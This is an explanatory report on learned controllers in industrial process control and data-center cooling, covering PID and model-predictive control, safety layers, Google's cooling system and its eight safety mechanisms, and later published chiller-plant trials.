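# Machine-learning controllers in industrial plants, power grids and data-center cooling

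## How industrial processes are controlled and where learned software fits

Industrial process control is the automatic adjustment of valves, fans, pumps, burners and breakers to keep temperatures, pressures, flows and voltages near the values a plant needs. For most of its history, engineers have written the rules for those adjustments by hand. Since the 2010s, some operators of data centers, chemical plants and power grids have given part of the work to learned controllers, software that chooses control actions using a model or policy fitted to data instead of hand-written rules. Grid operators also use machine learning indirectly, to forecast demand and wind and solar output. These forecasts inform dispatch, the decision about which generators run, and at what output, to meet electricity demand. In each case the software joins a system that already has controllers, operators and protective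 equipment, and its possible effects depend largely on where in that system its outputs go.

### From sensor to valve

The cooling of a large data center is one example. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual layout, based on work at Google. A chiller and evaporative cooling towers cool water and send it to dozens of air handling units on the server floor. Inside each unit, hot air from the servers gives up heat to the cold water, and a fan blows the cooled air into the aisle that the servers draw from. The warmed water goes back to the chiller. Each unit has two controls, one for the fan speed and one for how far the cold-water valve opens.

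A sensor measures the temperature of the air leaving the unit. A controller compares that measurement with the setpoint, or target value, and calculates a new valve position. An actuator, here a small motor, moves the valve. This changes the air temperature, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, calls this a control loop, and most of an industrial plant consists of such loops.

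The controller in the middle is usually a PID controller, short for proportional-integral-derivative. It computes

$$u(t) = K\left(e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right)$$

where *u* is the output (the valve opening), *e* is the error (setpoint minus measurement), and *K*, *T<sub>i</sub>* and *T<sub>d</sub>* are numbers that an engineer tunes. Suppose the setpoint is 20 °C, the air leaves at 22 °C, and *K* is −10 percentage points of valve opening per degree, negative because air that is too warm needs a wider valve. The proportional term then contributes 20 points of opening. If the two-degree error lasts for as long as *T<sub>i</sub>*, say five minutes, the integral term adds another 20, and it keeps growing until the error disappears. That is how the loop removes the small offset that the proportional term would leave behind. The derivative term follows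 the trend. Once the air is cooling by a degree a minute, and with *T<sub>d</sub>* at half a minute, it takes 5 points off the opening so that the temperature does not overshoot.

*Give us PID controllers and we can control the world* (Hägglund and Guzmán, 2024) puts PID's share of industrial control solutions above 90%. Hägglund and Guzmán are PID enthusiasts, but *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025), which introduces process engineers to a rival method, also describes PID as dominant at this level.

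### Setpoints, prediction and the operator

A PID controller holds a process at a target value, or setpoint, such as 20 °C, that is set outside the controller. The setpoint often comes from another loop, since engineers nest loops so that a slower one supplies the target for a faster one. In a refinery or chemical plant, the networked computers that run the ordinary loops, displays and alarms form a distributed control system (DCS). A supervisory controller in the DCS sends setpoints to the field controllers and collects their data. According to NIST, cycle times across these layers range from milliseconds to minutes.

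On the server floor that Lazic and colleagues worked on, each air handling unit had its own PID controller, which responded only to nearby sensors. Without coordination, the units could settle into a state in which some did very little while others ran at full capacity to compensate. A supervisory layer of software used rules of thumb to readjust the local controls and spread the work more evenly.

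Model-predictive control (MPC) does this kind of coordination by calculation. It uses a model of the process to predict several steps ahead, searches for the sequence of actions that best meets a chosen objective, carries out only the first action, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. For the server floor, the objective might combine staying close to the temperature target with minimizing power and water use. Operating limits are part of the calculation, so the search excludes valve openings outside the permitted range. Model errors don't accumulate from step to step because each new plan starts from sensor readings, not earlier predictions.

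Hägglund and Guzmán think MPC belongs above PID, where it can supply setpoints and leave fast local control to simpler loops. Part of their case concerns operators, who watch the process on screens, change setpoints and can switch a loop to manual mode. When a sensor needs replacing with one of a different range, staff put that PID loop in manual, fit the sensor, retune the controller and switch back while the plant runs. Under MPC, it is hard to put one part in manual while the rest carries on, and retuning means updating the process model, often a job for outside consultants. A learned controller that spans many loops is likely to share this difficulty.

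### Alarms, interlocks and safety systems

Everything described so far is for normal operation, but hazardous plants also have equipment for when normal operation fails. A server floor needs less of this equipment, so a clearer example is the same cooling loop on a chemical reactor, where the coolant holds back a reaction that speeds up as it gets hotter.

If the reactor temperature leaves its normal range, an alarm alerts the operator, who may have a few minutes to open a second coolant line. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that alarms do not normally count as safety systems in their own right. They give operators a chance to correct the problem before the safety equipment has to act.

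An interlock is fixed logic that prevents or forces an action when a stated condition holds. For example, one interlock might keep the feed valve shut unless the coolant pump is running, and another might stop the feed when the temperature passes a limit. HSE uses "interlock" only for logic that prevents an action and calls logic that forces one a "trip". Under its guidance, a preventive interlock releases by itself when the condition clears, while a trip should stay tripped unless someone has justified an automatic reset.

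Where the hazard is serious, a safety instrumented system (SIS) handles the trip, using separate sensors, logic and valves or breakers to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Engineers assign each of its functions a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how reliably it must work. NIST explains that the SIS is kept separate because a failure in the ordinary control system should not damage the safety function. Designers historically kept the two systems physically apart and unconnected, though some modern products let them exchange data. The last layer is mechanical relief, such as a spring-loaded valve that opens under excess pressure without software or electricity. HSE recommends this diversity because two electronic systems can fail from the same cause, while a spring is unlikely to fail with them.

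These layers, such as an interlock that blocks a dangerous valve movement, work the same way whether the command comes from an operator, a PID controller or a neural network. They leave gaps because engineers design them against hazards identified beforehand, and an action may waste energy, spoil a batch or wear out a pump without crossing a safety limit. HSE also warns that failures in ordinary control can place more frequent demands on the safety system and so raise the overall chance that it fails when needed. By that reasoning, a learned controller that saves money by running closer to a limit, and sometimes crosses it, reduces the protection even if every trip works.

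### Four degrees of authority

A learned model can enter this arrangement at several points. The table sorts them by what happens to the model's output, using the server-floor loop as an example.

| Degree of authority | Example output | What comes between the output and the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Server heat load over the next hour | A person or another program decides what, if anything, to do |
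| Recommends | A proposed air setpoint of 21 °C | An operator accepts or rejects it |
| Changes setpoints in closed loop | 21 °C, written to the PID controller | The PID controller moves the valve toward the target |
| Moves actuators directly | Valve to 60% open | Only whatever limits and interlocks the engineers have added |

NIST, like control engineers in general, calls a system "closed loop" if its output feeds back to its input, as in any thermostat. Applied to learned software, the term means that the software's outputs reach the equipment without a person approving each one, so it covers the last two rows of the table.

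*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, discusses two of the lighter degrees, using machine learning to make forecasts more accurate and, separately, to give control-room staff recommendations in real time. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes setpoint control of a heating network at a research factory of the Technical University of Darmstadt. The learned software there switches gas-fired units and a heat store on and off and gives them setpoints, while the existing local controls still run the pumps and valves. If the temperature in a buffer tank leaves its permitted band, the older rule-based program takes over until the temperature returns. That program is a fallback controller, a simpler, trusted controller that steps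 in when the learned one is off or fails a check. Of these examples, the software used by Lazic and colleagues had the most direct control, setting fan speeds and valve openings itself every 30 seconds in place of the local PID controllers.

That software is also a good reason to consider what a model can control before considering what type of model it is. Its learned model was linear, yet it directly commanded the cooling equipment. A far more elaborate neural network that only forecasts tomorrow's wind cannot move anything. When the forecast is wrong, a dispatcher or a scheduling program still decides what the generators do, and there may be hours in which to notice the error. A wrong valve command takes effect at once, and no operator can review dozens of commands every half minute. How bad the result is depends on the equipment, the limits in the software and the layers of protection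 around it. The type of model affects how often errors happen and how hard they are to diagnose, but has much less effect on how far they spread.

The degrees are an imperfect scale of danger, because an operator who accepts every recommendation without looking has in effect given the software closed-loop control. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that staff who rely on such tools may miss safety information that the tool missed, and may lose the skill to run the plant by hand. It also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

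Giving a learned controller more authority can also improve control. *LC-Opt* (2025), a simulated benchmark for liquid-cooled data centers, compared a learned controller for groups of servers with and without command of the valves. Temperatures stayed in the ideal range 77% of the time with valve control and 65% without it, less than under conventional rules. Valve control also increased cooling power at the server level by about 4%. These results come from simulation, where a bad valve command can't do any harm.

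*The autonomous industrial plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues, 2020) proposed six levels of autonomy for industrial plants, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), modeled on the scale for self-driving cars. In the version in Control Global's *Industrial autonomy*, operators lead at levels 0 to 2, the system leads with human help at levels 3 and 4, and no people are needed at level 5. Scales like this describe how a plant and its staff share the work overall. They are less useful for describing a single piece of software, because "the system leads" could mean that a model adjusts one setpoint within two degrees or that it commands every valve.

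### Reinforcement learning and where it trains

Many learned controllers come from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a policy by trial to maximize a numerical reward. In the Darmstadt network, the *state* is the information available at each decision: tank temperatures, heat demand, which units are running and for how long, and the price of electricity. Every three minutes, the software chooses an *action*, which sets each of four devices to one of three options (the boiler can be off or on at one of two setpoints), giving at most 81 combinations. The *reward* is a single score, reduced by the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance and by penalties for water below its target temperature, for switching units on and for running them too briefly. The *policy* maps states to actions. Training adjusts it to raise the expected sum of future rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$,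 where *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ, a little below one, makes distant rewards count for less. The sum over time matters because storing heat at noon may not save money until the evening.

A simulator is the cheapest place to run the trials. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that researchers with a simulator can generate millions of trial runs at almost no extra cost. The weakness is that the simulator may not match the plant closely enough. Lademann and colleagues report that their calibrated simulator came within 6% of the measured electrical energy and 5% of the gas over two days. The policy trained in it ran the real network stably but performed significantly worse than it had in simulation.

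Training on logged data requires no simulator and carries no risk, but the log contains only what earlier controllers did. Lazic and colleagues had a week of records from PID controllers that held the leaving air at a fixed offset above the temperature of the incoming water. A model fitted to those records could learn the offset without learning what the valve does. They got a better model from three hours of experiments on the live floor. The software moved every fan and valve in small random steps, with a cap on step size, inside a range that past operation had shown to be safe.

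Training a controller on the plant itself gives the most relevant data, but it also exposes real equipment to actions whose effects nobody yet knows. A data center can tolerate small temperature swings for an afternoon, while a reactor or a transmission grid allows much less room for experiment.

### Why industry tries learning at all

Because PID is widespread and well understood, learned controllers have to be justified by what PID does badly, starting with controlling coupled variables. The temperature along a row of servers depends on several air handling units at once and responds slowly, so the PID controllers on Google's server floor regulated the air leaving each unit as a proxy for the temperature along the row. In the Darmstadt network, gas units, storage, heat demand and hourly electricity prices all interact. Engineers can model such a system and control it with MPC, but Lademann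 and colleagues stress how much work an accurate model takes, and manufacturers often do not disclose how their components behave.

Plants also drift as heat exchangers foul, catalysts lose activity, and valves begin to stick. In *Lessons Learned during 50 Years in Control*, Hägglund cites a paper-mill audit in which about 30% of control loops had valves that stuck or had slack. Engineers can retune a PID controller for changed conditions if they notice the change and have time. Software that keeps learning from the plant could in principle follow the drift without their help, but Hägglund warns, from experience with self-tuning controllers, against letting a controller adapt while its loop is oscillating. A sticking valve is a common cause of oscillation, and the proper remedy is to repair the valve.

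Some control work is still manual. Operators adjust setpoints during the shift as weather, feedstock and load change, or leave them at cautious values, which raises operating costs. Heat Pumping Technologies' *AI-Driven Predictive Control for Data Center HVAC Systems* criticizes the second practice in data-center cooling, where engineers tune fixed setpoints and PID loops with safety margins that ignore the more complicated thermal behavior. *Autonomous systems*, from the equipment maker ABB, describes a research project to reduce manual interventions by operators and eventually have software agents run whole process sections, though these are the vendor's goals rather than results. Setup also takes labor. Lazic and colleagues say that configuring the cooling control for a new server floor typically took weeks, while their system needed a few hours of learning.

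Earlier attempts to replace PID controllers have had little success. Hägglund and Guzmán write that many academics in the 1970s and 1980s expected adaptive controllers to replace PID, and that fuzzy controllers raised similar hopes in the 1990s. The adaptive controllers proved fragile, and both kinds are rare in industry today. There may be little left to gain in controlling a single loop. In one comparison they cite, covering 124 typical processes, more complex linear controllers never reduced the error after a disturbance by more than half. They take this to show that PID is close to optimal, although cutting the error by as much as half would be a large improvement. Bloor and colleagues report that much RL research on single loops now tunes or augments the PID controller rather than replacing it. They also point out that standard RL does not by itself guarantee stability or the removal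 of a lasting offset, both of which control engineers expect. Learned software seems to have more to offer one level up, in choosing setpoints, where the coupling and daily adjustments occur.

### Unfamiliar conditions and wrong actions

A model fitted to data may be unreliable outside the range of conditions in that data. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. Suppose a cooling model was trained on months of data in which the chilled water always arrived at 20 to 21 °C. If a chiller fails in a heat wave and the water arrives at 26 °C, the model has no examples of how much cooling a given valve opening provides at that temperature, so its predictions are extrapolations. Shift can also happen gradually, as equipment wears or a production process changes. Such gradual changes are a reason to use learning, but they can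 also make a trained model less accurate, which CISA calls model drift.

An erroneous action is a command that is wrong for the real state of the plant, whatever the cause. If the sensor in the leaving air breaks and reads 17 °C while the air is at 25 °C, a learned controller will probably close the valve, and so will a PID controller. This can happen even when the weather, the load and the upstream equipment are all normal. A badly weighted reward or a programming mistake can also produce wrong commands under normal conditions, while a model that meets new conditions may extrapolate well enough to do no harm.

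## Google's data-center cooling system

Google's cooling controller is probably the best-known learned controller in industry. It first recommended settings to operators and later applied them itself. Almost everything public about it comes from two company blog posts, from 2016 and 2018. Also in 2018, Lazic and colleagues published a peer-reviewed Google study of a different controller, which managed cooling on the server floor. The two are easy to mix up, but they controlled different equipment and their savings are not comparable.

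### Recommendations that operators applied by hand

According to Kava (2014), *Better data centers through machine learning*, the work began as a side project by Jim Gao, a Google data-center engineer, under the company's "20 percent" tradition of setting aside time for work outside one's official job. Gao's neural networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy used by its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.12, for example, every unit of energy for computing comes with 0.12 units of overhead, mostly cooling and electrical losses.

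Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then joined the project. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe three ensembles, each a group of neural networks trained to make the same prediction. The networks were trained on historical records of temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints from thousands of sensors. One ensemble predicted average future PUE. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the software could check whether a recommendation would push the building past its operating limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and applied them by hand.

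Google tested the system at one live data center by switching the recommendations on and off. PUE dropped sharply when they were on and jumped back up when they were off. Evans and Gao report a 40% reduction in cooling energy, though they describe it as "consistent" in one place and write "up to" 40% in another. They equate this with a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, which implies that cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead at that site. If the PUE had been 1.12, a 15% cut in overhead would have lowered it to about 1.10 and reduced the building's total energy use by 1.6%, which is still a lot of electricity in a large data center.

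The rebound makes the weather an unlikely explanation for the drop on the day in the chart. But the chart shows only one "typical" day, and Evans and Gao do not give the number of test days, the weather or the server load. Data Centre Magazine (2026) misreports the figure as a 15% improvement in PUE itself, which would take a PUE of 1.12 down to 0.95. A PUE below 1 is impossible, because the building would be using less energy than the computers inside it.

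### Direct control in a five-minute cycle

Operators learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018) say in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators asked whether the site could get similar savings without the manual work. Google responded by letting the software control the cooling directly, in a closed loop.

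Every five minutes, software in the cloud takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy efficiency and temperature. The software discards actions that would break its safety constraints and picks those with the lowest predicted energy use. It sends them to the data center, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

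Gamble and Gao do not list the actions the 2018 system could take. Lazic and colleagues describe Google's earlier PUE work as adjusting the temperature of the water leaving the cooling tower and the setpoints for injecting chilled water. The 2018 system probably also worked mainly through setpoints, while conventional control loops moved the valves and pumps. In that case, the local loops would keep regulating between cloud instructions, and a five-minute cycle would be fast enough. This arrangement would also give operators a little time to notice a bad setting before it fully affected the servers.

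Some of the system's choices surprised the staff. Dan Fuenffinger, an operator, told Gamble and Gao that it had learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018) relays a report that, during a tornado watch at a site in the Midwest, the software changed the cooling plant's settings in a way that operators found counterintuitive. On closer inspection, the new settings were the right ones for saving energy in those conditions. Both stories are favorable and reached the public through Google or the trade press, so they don't show how often a surprising action was a mistake.

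### The eight safety mechanisms

Gamble and Gao name eight mechanisms, explaining a few at some length and giving the others a line each. They mostly don't say which failure each mechanism corresponds to, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Mechanism | What it does | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes candidate actions in which the model has low confidence | The model has little relevant experience, so its prediction may be wrong |
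| Two-layer verification | Checks actions against the operators' limits in the cloud, then against the site's own limits | The software picks a setting outside the permitted range, or a fault in the cloud lets one through |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud software and the physical plant in contact | A lost connection leaves the plant following old instructions |
| Continuous monitoring | Watches for broken safety constraints during AI control | An action passes the checks but turns out worse than predicted |
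| Automatic failover | Puts the system in a neutral state after a violation | Nobody reacts in time |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover | The switch itself jolts pumps, valves or chillers |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Runs the cooling with conventional automation after AI control ends | The servers still need cooling when the learned controller is off |
| Human override | Lets an operator supersede any AI action, or leave AI control at any time | Something is wrong that the software does not detect |

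The first two act before a command reaches the equipment. Gamble and Gao do not explain how the software calculates its confidence in an action. DeepMind and Google later tested a related controller in two commercial buildings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports that this controller used how much the neural networks in an ensemble disagreed. If the data-center system did the same, it would tend to reject actions unlike those in its records, because networks trained from different starting points usually disagree where they have few examples. But networks that learned from the same records can also agree on a wrong answer.

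The second check, at the site, is valuable because it does not depend on the cloud software working properly. Together the two checks form a constraint layer, whose basic weakness is that it enforces only the limits someone has written down.

Sensor faults are harder for this arrangement to catch, because a setpoint chosen from a wrong reading may be well within the limits at both layers. Continuous monitoring will also miss the fault if it relies on the same sensor. Only a second sensor, an alarm elsewhere or an alert operator could then detect it. Google may well have compared sensors, but Gamble and Gao do not mention it.

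Failover, smooth transfer and the backup rules all limit how long a bad situation lasts. The backup rules serve as a fallback controller, and using the site's existing automation for this has a clear advantage because staff already know how it behaves. Gamble and Gao do not say whether the "neutral state" means those same rules or an intermediate holding position. For operators, the hard part of overriding the software is knowing when to do it, because a setting that looks strange can be a good one, as happened during the tornado watch.

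### What the 12% and 30% figures measure

Gamble and Gao report that the directly controlled system improved on past performance by 12% at launch and by around 30% after nine months. The measure is kilowatts of electrical power per ton of cooling, where a ton is a rate of heat removal equal to roughly 3.5 kW. A plant that used 0.50 kW per ton would use 0.35 after a 30% improvement. Dividing by the cooling delivered is sensible because otherwise a drop in server load would look like an efficiency gain.

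Measuring power per ton of cooling does not remove the effect of the weather, because chillers and cooling towers need less power per ton when the outside air is cool. The published curve runs from September 2017 to July 2018 as a trailing twelve-month average, so it includes a whole autumn and winter after launch. A weather-adjusted baseline would deal with this, but Gamble and Gao describe theirs only as the historical baseline before AI control. They attribute the improvement to data, and the number of training examples rose over the same period from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. Savings also grew over time in the later building trials, and Luo and colleagues offered three possible reasons that could also apply here: more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather.

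The 30% and the 40% reported in 2016 also use different measures and baselines, so the later figure does not continue from the earlier one. The 2016 figure compared cooling energy at one site with the recommendations on and off, while the later one compared kilowatts per ton across several sites with a historical period. It is unclear whether that period included months when operators were already following the software's recommendations. If it did, the 30% would come on top of part of the earlier gain.

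Google also deliberately gave up some energy savings. Gamble and Gao write that they confined the system to a narrower operating range to put safety and reliability first, and that they planned to widen it as the technology matured. A narrow range keeps the equipment close to conditions that operators know and that appear often in the training data, but it prevents the software from finding or using more efficient settings outside that range. Gamble and Gao do not estimate how much more energy a wider range would have saved.

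### The server-floor study

Gamble and Gao's system managed the production of cold water, as far as the public descriptions show. Lazic and colleagues worked further along the same cooling loop, with a system that controlled how the air handling units on one server floor used that water. They presented the study at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and published the method in enough detail to show how each part works.

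The model predicts the temperatures and air pressures on the floor 30 seconds ahead:

$$x[t] = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k\,x[t-k] + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k\,u[t-k] + C\,d[t-1]$$

Here *x* is the measured temperatures and pressure differences, *u* is the fan speeds and valve openings, and *d* is the conditions the controller cannot change, which are the incoming water temperature and the servers' power draw. The matrices *A*, *B* and *C* contain the weights to learn. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the last five readings and commands, which cover two and a half minutes.

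A model of a floor with dozens of units would normally need very many weights. The team reduced this number by letting each location depend only on nearby units and by sharing weights between locations with the same layout. They used the median of each local group of sensors for pressure and cold-aisle temperature, so a single broken sensor would have little effect.

The software started out with a model that predicted no change at all. During the three hours of random experiments, it chose each new fan or valve setting by this rule:

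$$u[t+1] = \max\bigl(u_{\min},\ \min(u_{\max},\ u[t]+v)\bigr), \qquad v \sim \text{Uniform}(-\Delta, \Delta)$$

Suppose the safe range for a valve is 20% to 80% open and the largest step, Δ, is 5 points. If the valve is at 78% and the step drawn is +4, the formula sets it to 80% instead of 82%. The cap on each step was meant to limit wear on the equipment. A conference reviewer asked Lazic and colleagues whether they also monitored temperatures at critical points during this phase. The published method describes only the limits on fans and valves, which protect the servers indirectly.

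After the exploration, the software used the model for MPC, searching for the commands that best balanced two penalties, one for missing the temperature and pressure targets and one for running fans and valves above their minimum. The range and step limits were still hard limits, but the optimization set no hard limit on temperature, only a penalty that grew with the square of the error. Each plan assumed that water temperature and server load would stay constant. The model also kept learning, but only from readings it had predicted badly, because readings from hours of steady operation would otherwise have far outnumbered the more informative ones.

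The team compared this exploration model with the one fitted to PID records and with a third, fitted to three hours of data in which the software always chose the settings it currently estimated to be best. Each model controlled the floor for about a day. The exploration model had the lowest cost in every band of water temperature and server load. The third model had the highest cost, even though its data covered a wider range of settings than the PID records, because those data included too little information about the effects of settings other than the estimated best.

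The comparison covered one day of learned control and one week of control by the existing PID controllers. Both kept the air leaving each unit at the same temperature offset from the incoming water. The costs below are in the units of the learned controller's objective, which uses squared terms to approximate the cost of fan power and water. They cover only the roughly 74% of readings in which both targets were nearly met.

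| Incoming water | Server load (share of maximum) | PID cost | Learned controller cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 0.7 | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 0.7 | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 0.7 | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 0.7 | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |
| All | All | 142.2 | 116.7 | −18% |

The learned controller performed best under heavy load, when coordinating the units matters most, and worse than PID under light load. PID also kept the temperature closer to its target, though at higher air pressure.

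The cost advantage was smaller. The controller in the table cost 94% as much to run as PID. A second version, which targeted the temperature in the aisles directly and could let it run slightly higher, cost 90.7% as much. Lazic and colleagues therefore put the potential saving at about 9% of server-floor cooling costs and note that a precise figure would need longer experiments. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) nevertheless cites the study for a "rigorously documented" cost reduction of 17.9% at Google's data centers. That figure comes from the last row of the table, which uses the squared units rather than dollars, and it covers one floor on one day. The same paper also attributes to Lazic and colleagues a criticism of the 40% claim for its lack of peer review, but their study contains no such criticism and refers to DeepMind's result as a successful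 demonstration.

Another reviewer asked for a comparison with DeepMind's system or an explanation of why one was impossible, but the final paper has neither. The two controllers could in principle work together, since one sets the temperature of the water that the other receives. Lazic and colleagues expected joint control to save more.

### Whether the system is reinforcement learning

Neither blog post uses the term "reinforcement learning", but later writers often do. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes the data-center controller as an RL algorithm without qualification. Rawat, whose 2026 survey includes a chapter on RL in real deployments, declines to count it as RL unless a public primary source establishes that it was an RL controller rather than predictive control. Somewhat inconsistently, the same passage refers to the work as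 "earlier reinforcement learning".

The best evidence for the label comes from Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind or Google. They write that their core RL algorithm is "similar to the one used" for cooling Google's data centers, and cite the 2018 post. Rawat discusses their paper at length but does not address that sentence.

The disagreement is possible because the two kinds of controller can look almost the same from outside. Both predict the results of many candidate actions and choose the best. RL, as usually defined, also learns from the results of the controller's own choices. The building controller did this by retraining daily on the newest data and choosing actions with the updated predictions. It also explored, sometimes picking an action because its result was uncertain and therefore informative. Gamble and Gao describe a system that improves as data accumulate, which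 is consistent with RL, but they also say that it eliminated low-confidence actions, and they do not mention exploration.

The 2018 controller was probably RL in a broad sense. The word "similar" leaves room for differences, but the comparison is direct and was made by researchers at the same organizations. The case for calling the 2016 recommender RL is much weaker, because Evans and Gao describe only networks trained on historical records to predict PUE, temperature and pressure. RL is also a loose term, and Lazic and colleagues call their own work RL "in the wild" although its title refers to model-predictive control. For safety, it would be more useful to know whether the data-center system ever experimented on purpose, because a controller that explores will occasionally take actions whose results it cannot predict well, and the checks around it have to allow for that.

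### How widely it runs, and what Google has not published

In 2016 Evans and Gao planned to roll the recommendations out more broadly. In 2018 Gamble and Gao reported direct control in "multiple" data centers, which still appears to be Google's most specific public statement about how many use it. Data Centre Magazine reports that the system has run across the global fleet since 2016, but this conflicts with Google's own account of a test at one live site that July. *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, Google's current page on data-center sustainability, gives a fleet-wide PUE of 1.09 for 2025 but does not mention AI-controlled cooling. That average also reflects building design, climate and hardware, so it cannot show whether the controller is still in use.

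The 40% figure is better remembered than its context. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls it the industry's best-known benchmark, but cautions that reported savings from such systems are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to results at other operators' sites.

Evans and Gao promised an "upcoming publication" explaining how they did it. No full technical account of the data-center system seems to have followed, and the closest substitute is the 2022 paper on commercial buildings. Google has not released the list of settings the software controlled, the safety limits, the length of the tests or any adjustment for weather. It has also not published how often the local check rejected an action, the system failed over, or operators took back control. Without those counts, outsiders cannot tell how well the eight mechanisms worked.

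## Later cooling trials with published methods

Google never published a full technical account of its data-center controller, but more has been published about how the controllers in three later cooling projects learned. Google and Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems, let a controller learn on working chiller plants. Meta trained one in a simulator, and a group led by researchers at Tsinghua University trained one on old operating logs.

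Trials on real equipment are still unusual. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, sorted 28 studies of data-center control by how the researchers tested their methods. Eighteen used only simulation or recorded data, and five used physical equipment or a working facility. These counts are approximate because one person sorted the studies from their abstracts.

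### Learning on working chiller plants

Luo and colleagues ran their controller at two sites. One was a university chiller plant that cooled several campus buildings, and the other served a complex with a shopping center, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Both plants already had a "sequence of operations", a set of hand-written rules for when to switch equipment on and which setpoints to use. For the trial, the building management system could follow either those rules or the learned controller.

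Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements, such as temperatures, water flows and which machines were on. The team had picked these from 176 available measurements. The controller then returned 12 values. At one site these included a temperature setpoint for each of three chillers, targets for water flow and pressure, and the number of chillers, cooling towers and pumps to run. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over the five minutes.

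Except for the on/off commands, these values are setpoints. Rawat points out that the software does not replace the controllers that track them, so a chiller's own controls still set how hard the compressor runs. The building management system also checked each instruction and could change it before passing it on. Going back to the old rules was easy because they issued the same kind of command as the software.

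Together with Trane and the site managers, the team wrote down 59 constraints on actions and 24 on observations. An action constraint limits the instructions the controller can send, for example that a chiller setpoint may not exceed 42 °F. Software can guarantee that such a constraint is met by deleting every candidate instruction that breaks it. An observation constraint limits what the sensors read afterwards, for example that the chilled water must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C). That reading also depends on the weather, the building's demand and the condition of the equipment, so the controller can only predict whether an action will keep it within the limit.

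The predictions came from ten neural networks with the same design and different starting weights. For a candidate action *a* in state *s*, the software took the average μ and the standard deviation σ of the ten predictions of the constrained reading. It kept the action only if

$$\mu(s,a) + \sigma(s,a) \le u$$

where *u* is the limit. Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the networks predict, on average, that the water will peak at 44.6 °F over the next 15 minutes. If their standard deviation is 0.3 °F, the sum is 44.9 and the action survives. If it is 0.6 °F, the sum is 45.2 and the software deletes the action, although the average prediction is the same.

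The software usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for disagreement among the networks. In 5% of decisions, or about 14 a day, it replaced the penalty with a bonus for disagreement to collect informative data. These exploratory actions also had to pass both sets of constraints.

Writing the constraints was harder than enforcing them. A site manager could look at a situation and say whether it was acceptable, but had never needed to list every limit in mathematical form. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted action, so the controller returned control of the plant to the old rules. At other times, actions taken under the old rules broke the learned controller's limits, so the team and Trane loosened those limits. In one trial, the learned controller met the observation constraints about as often as the old rules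 did, and both occasionally broke them.

An operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the learned controller's instructions. The plant returned to the old rules automatically if a violation exceeded the tolerated amount, and either company could also end the learned control by hand. Trane then had to flip the switch again to resume it.

### Six difficulties, and the savings

Luo and colleagues list six difficulties: little data, complicated constraints, equipment and sensors that change over time, a short deadline for each decision, two operating modes, and actions whose effects last for very different lengths of time.

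The shortage of data affected almost everything else. The team had no accurate simulator, and a plant that records data every five minutes produces only about 300 examples a day. They did have several months of logs from the old rules, but like the PID records from Google's server floor, these contained few examples of alternative actions. Networks trained on the logs could predict energy use well from the weather and load while giving almost no weight to the actions.

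Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal the problem, so the team built tests from relationships that cooling engineers knew. For example, running two chillers at a low load should use more energy than running one. The team changed only the number of chillers and checked whether predicted energy use rose as chillers were added. Choosing the inputs more carefully fixed many of the failures. For some relationships, the team also had to discard the logs recorded under the old rules and train only on data from the learned controller's operation, even though the discarded logs were about ten times larger.

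Timing was another problem, because a change in water flow takes effect within about five minutes, but the constraints allowed a chiller to switch on and off at most once every two hours. Before turning one off, the software would have to predict whether the others could meet the cooling demand for that long. The team used hand-written rules for this decision and the networks for the rest. The trials were too short to compare different versions of the controller, so Luo and colleagues could not measure how much the rules and the networks each contributed.

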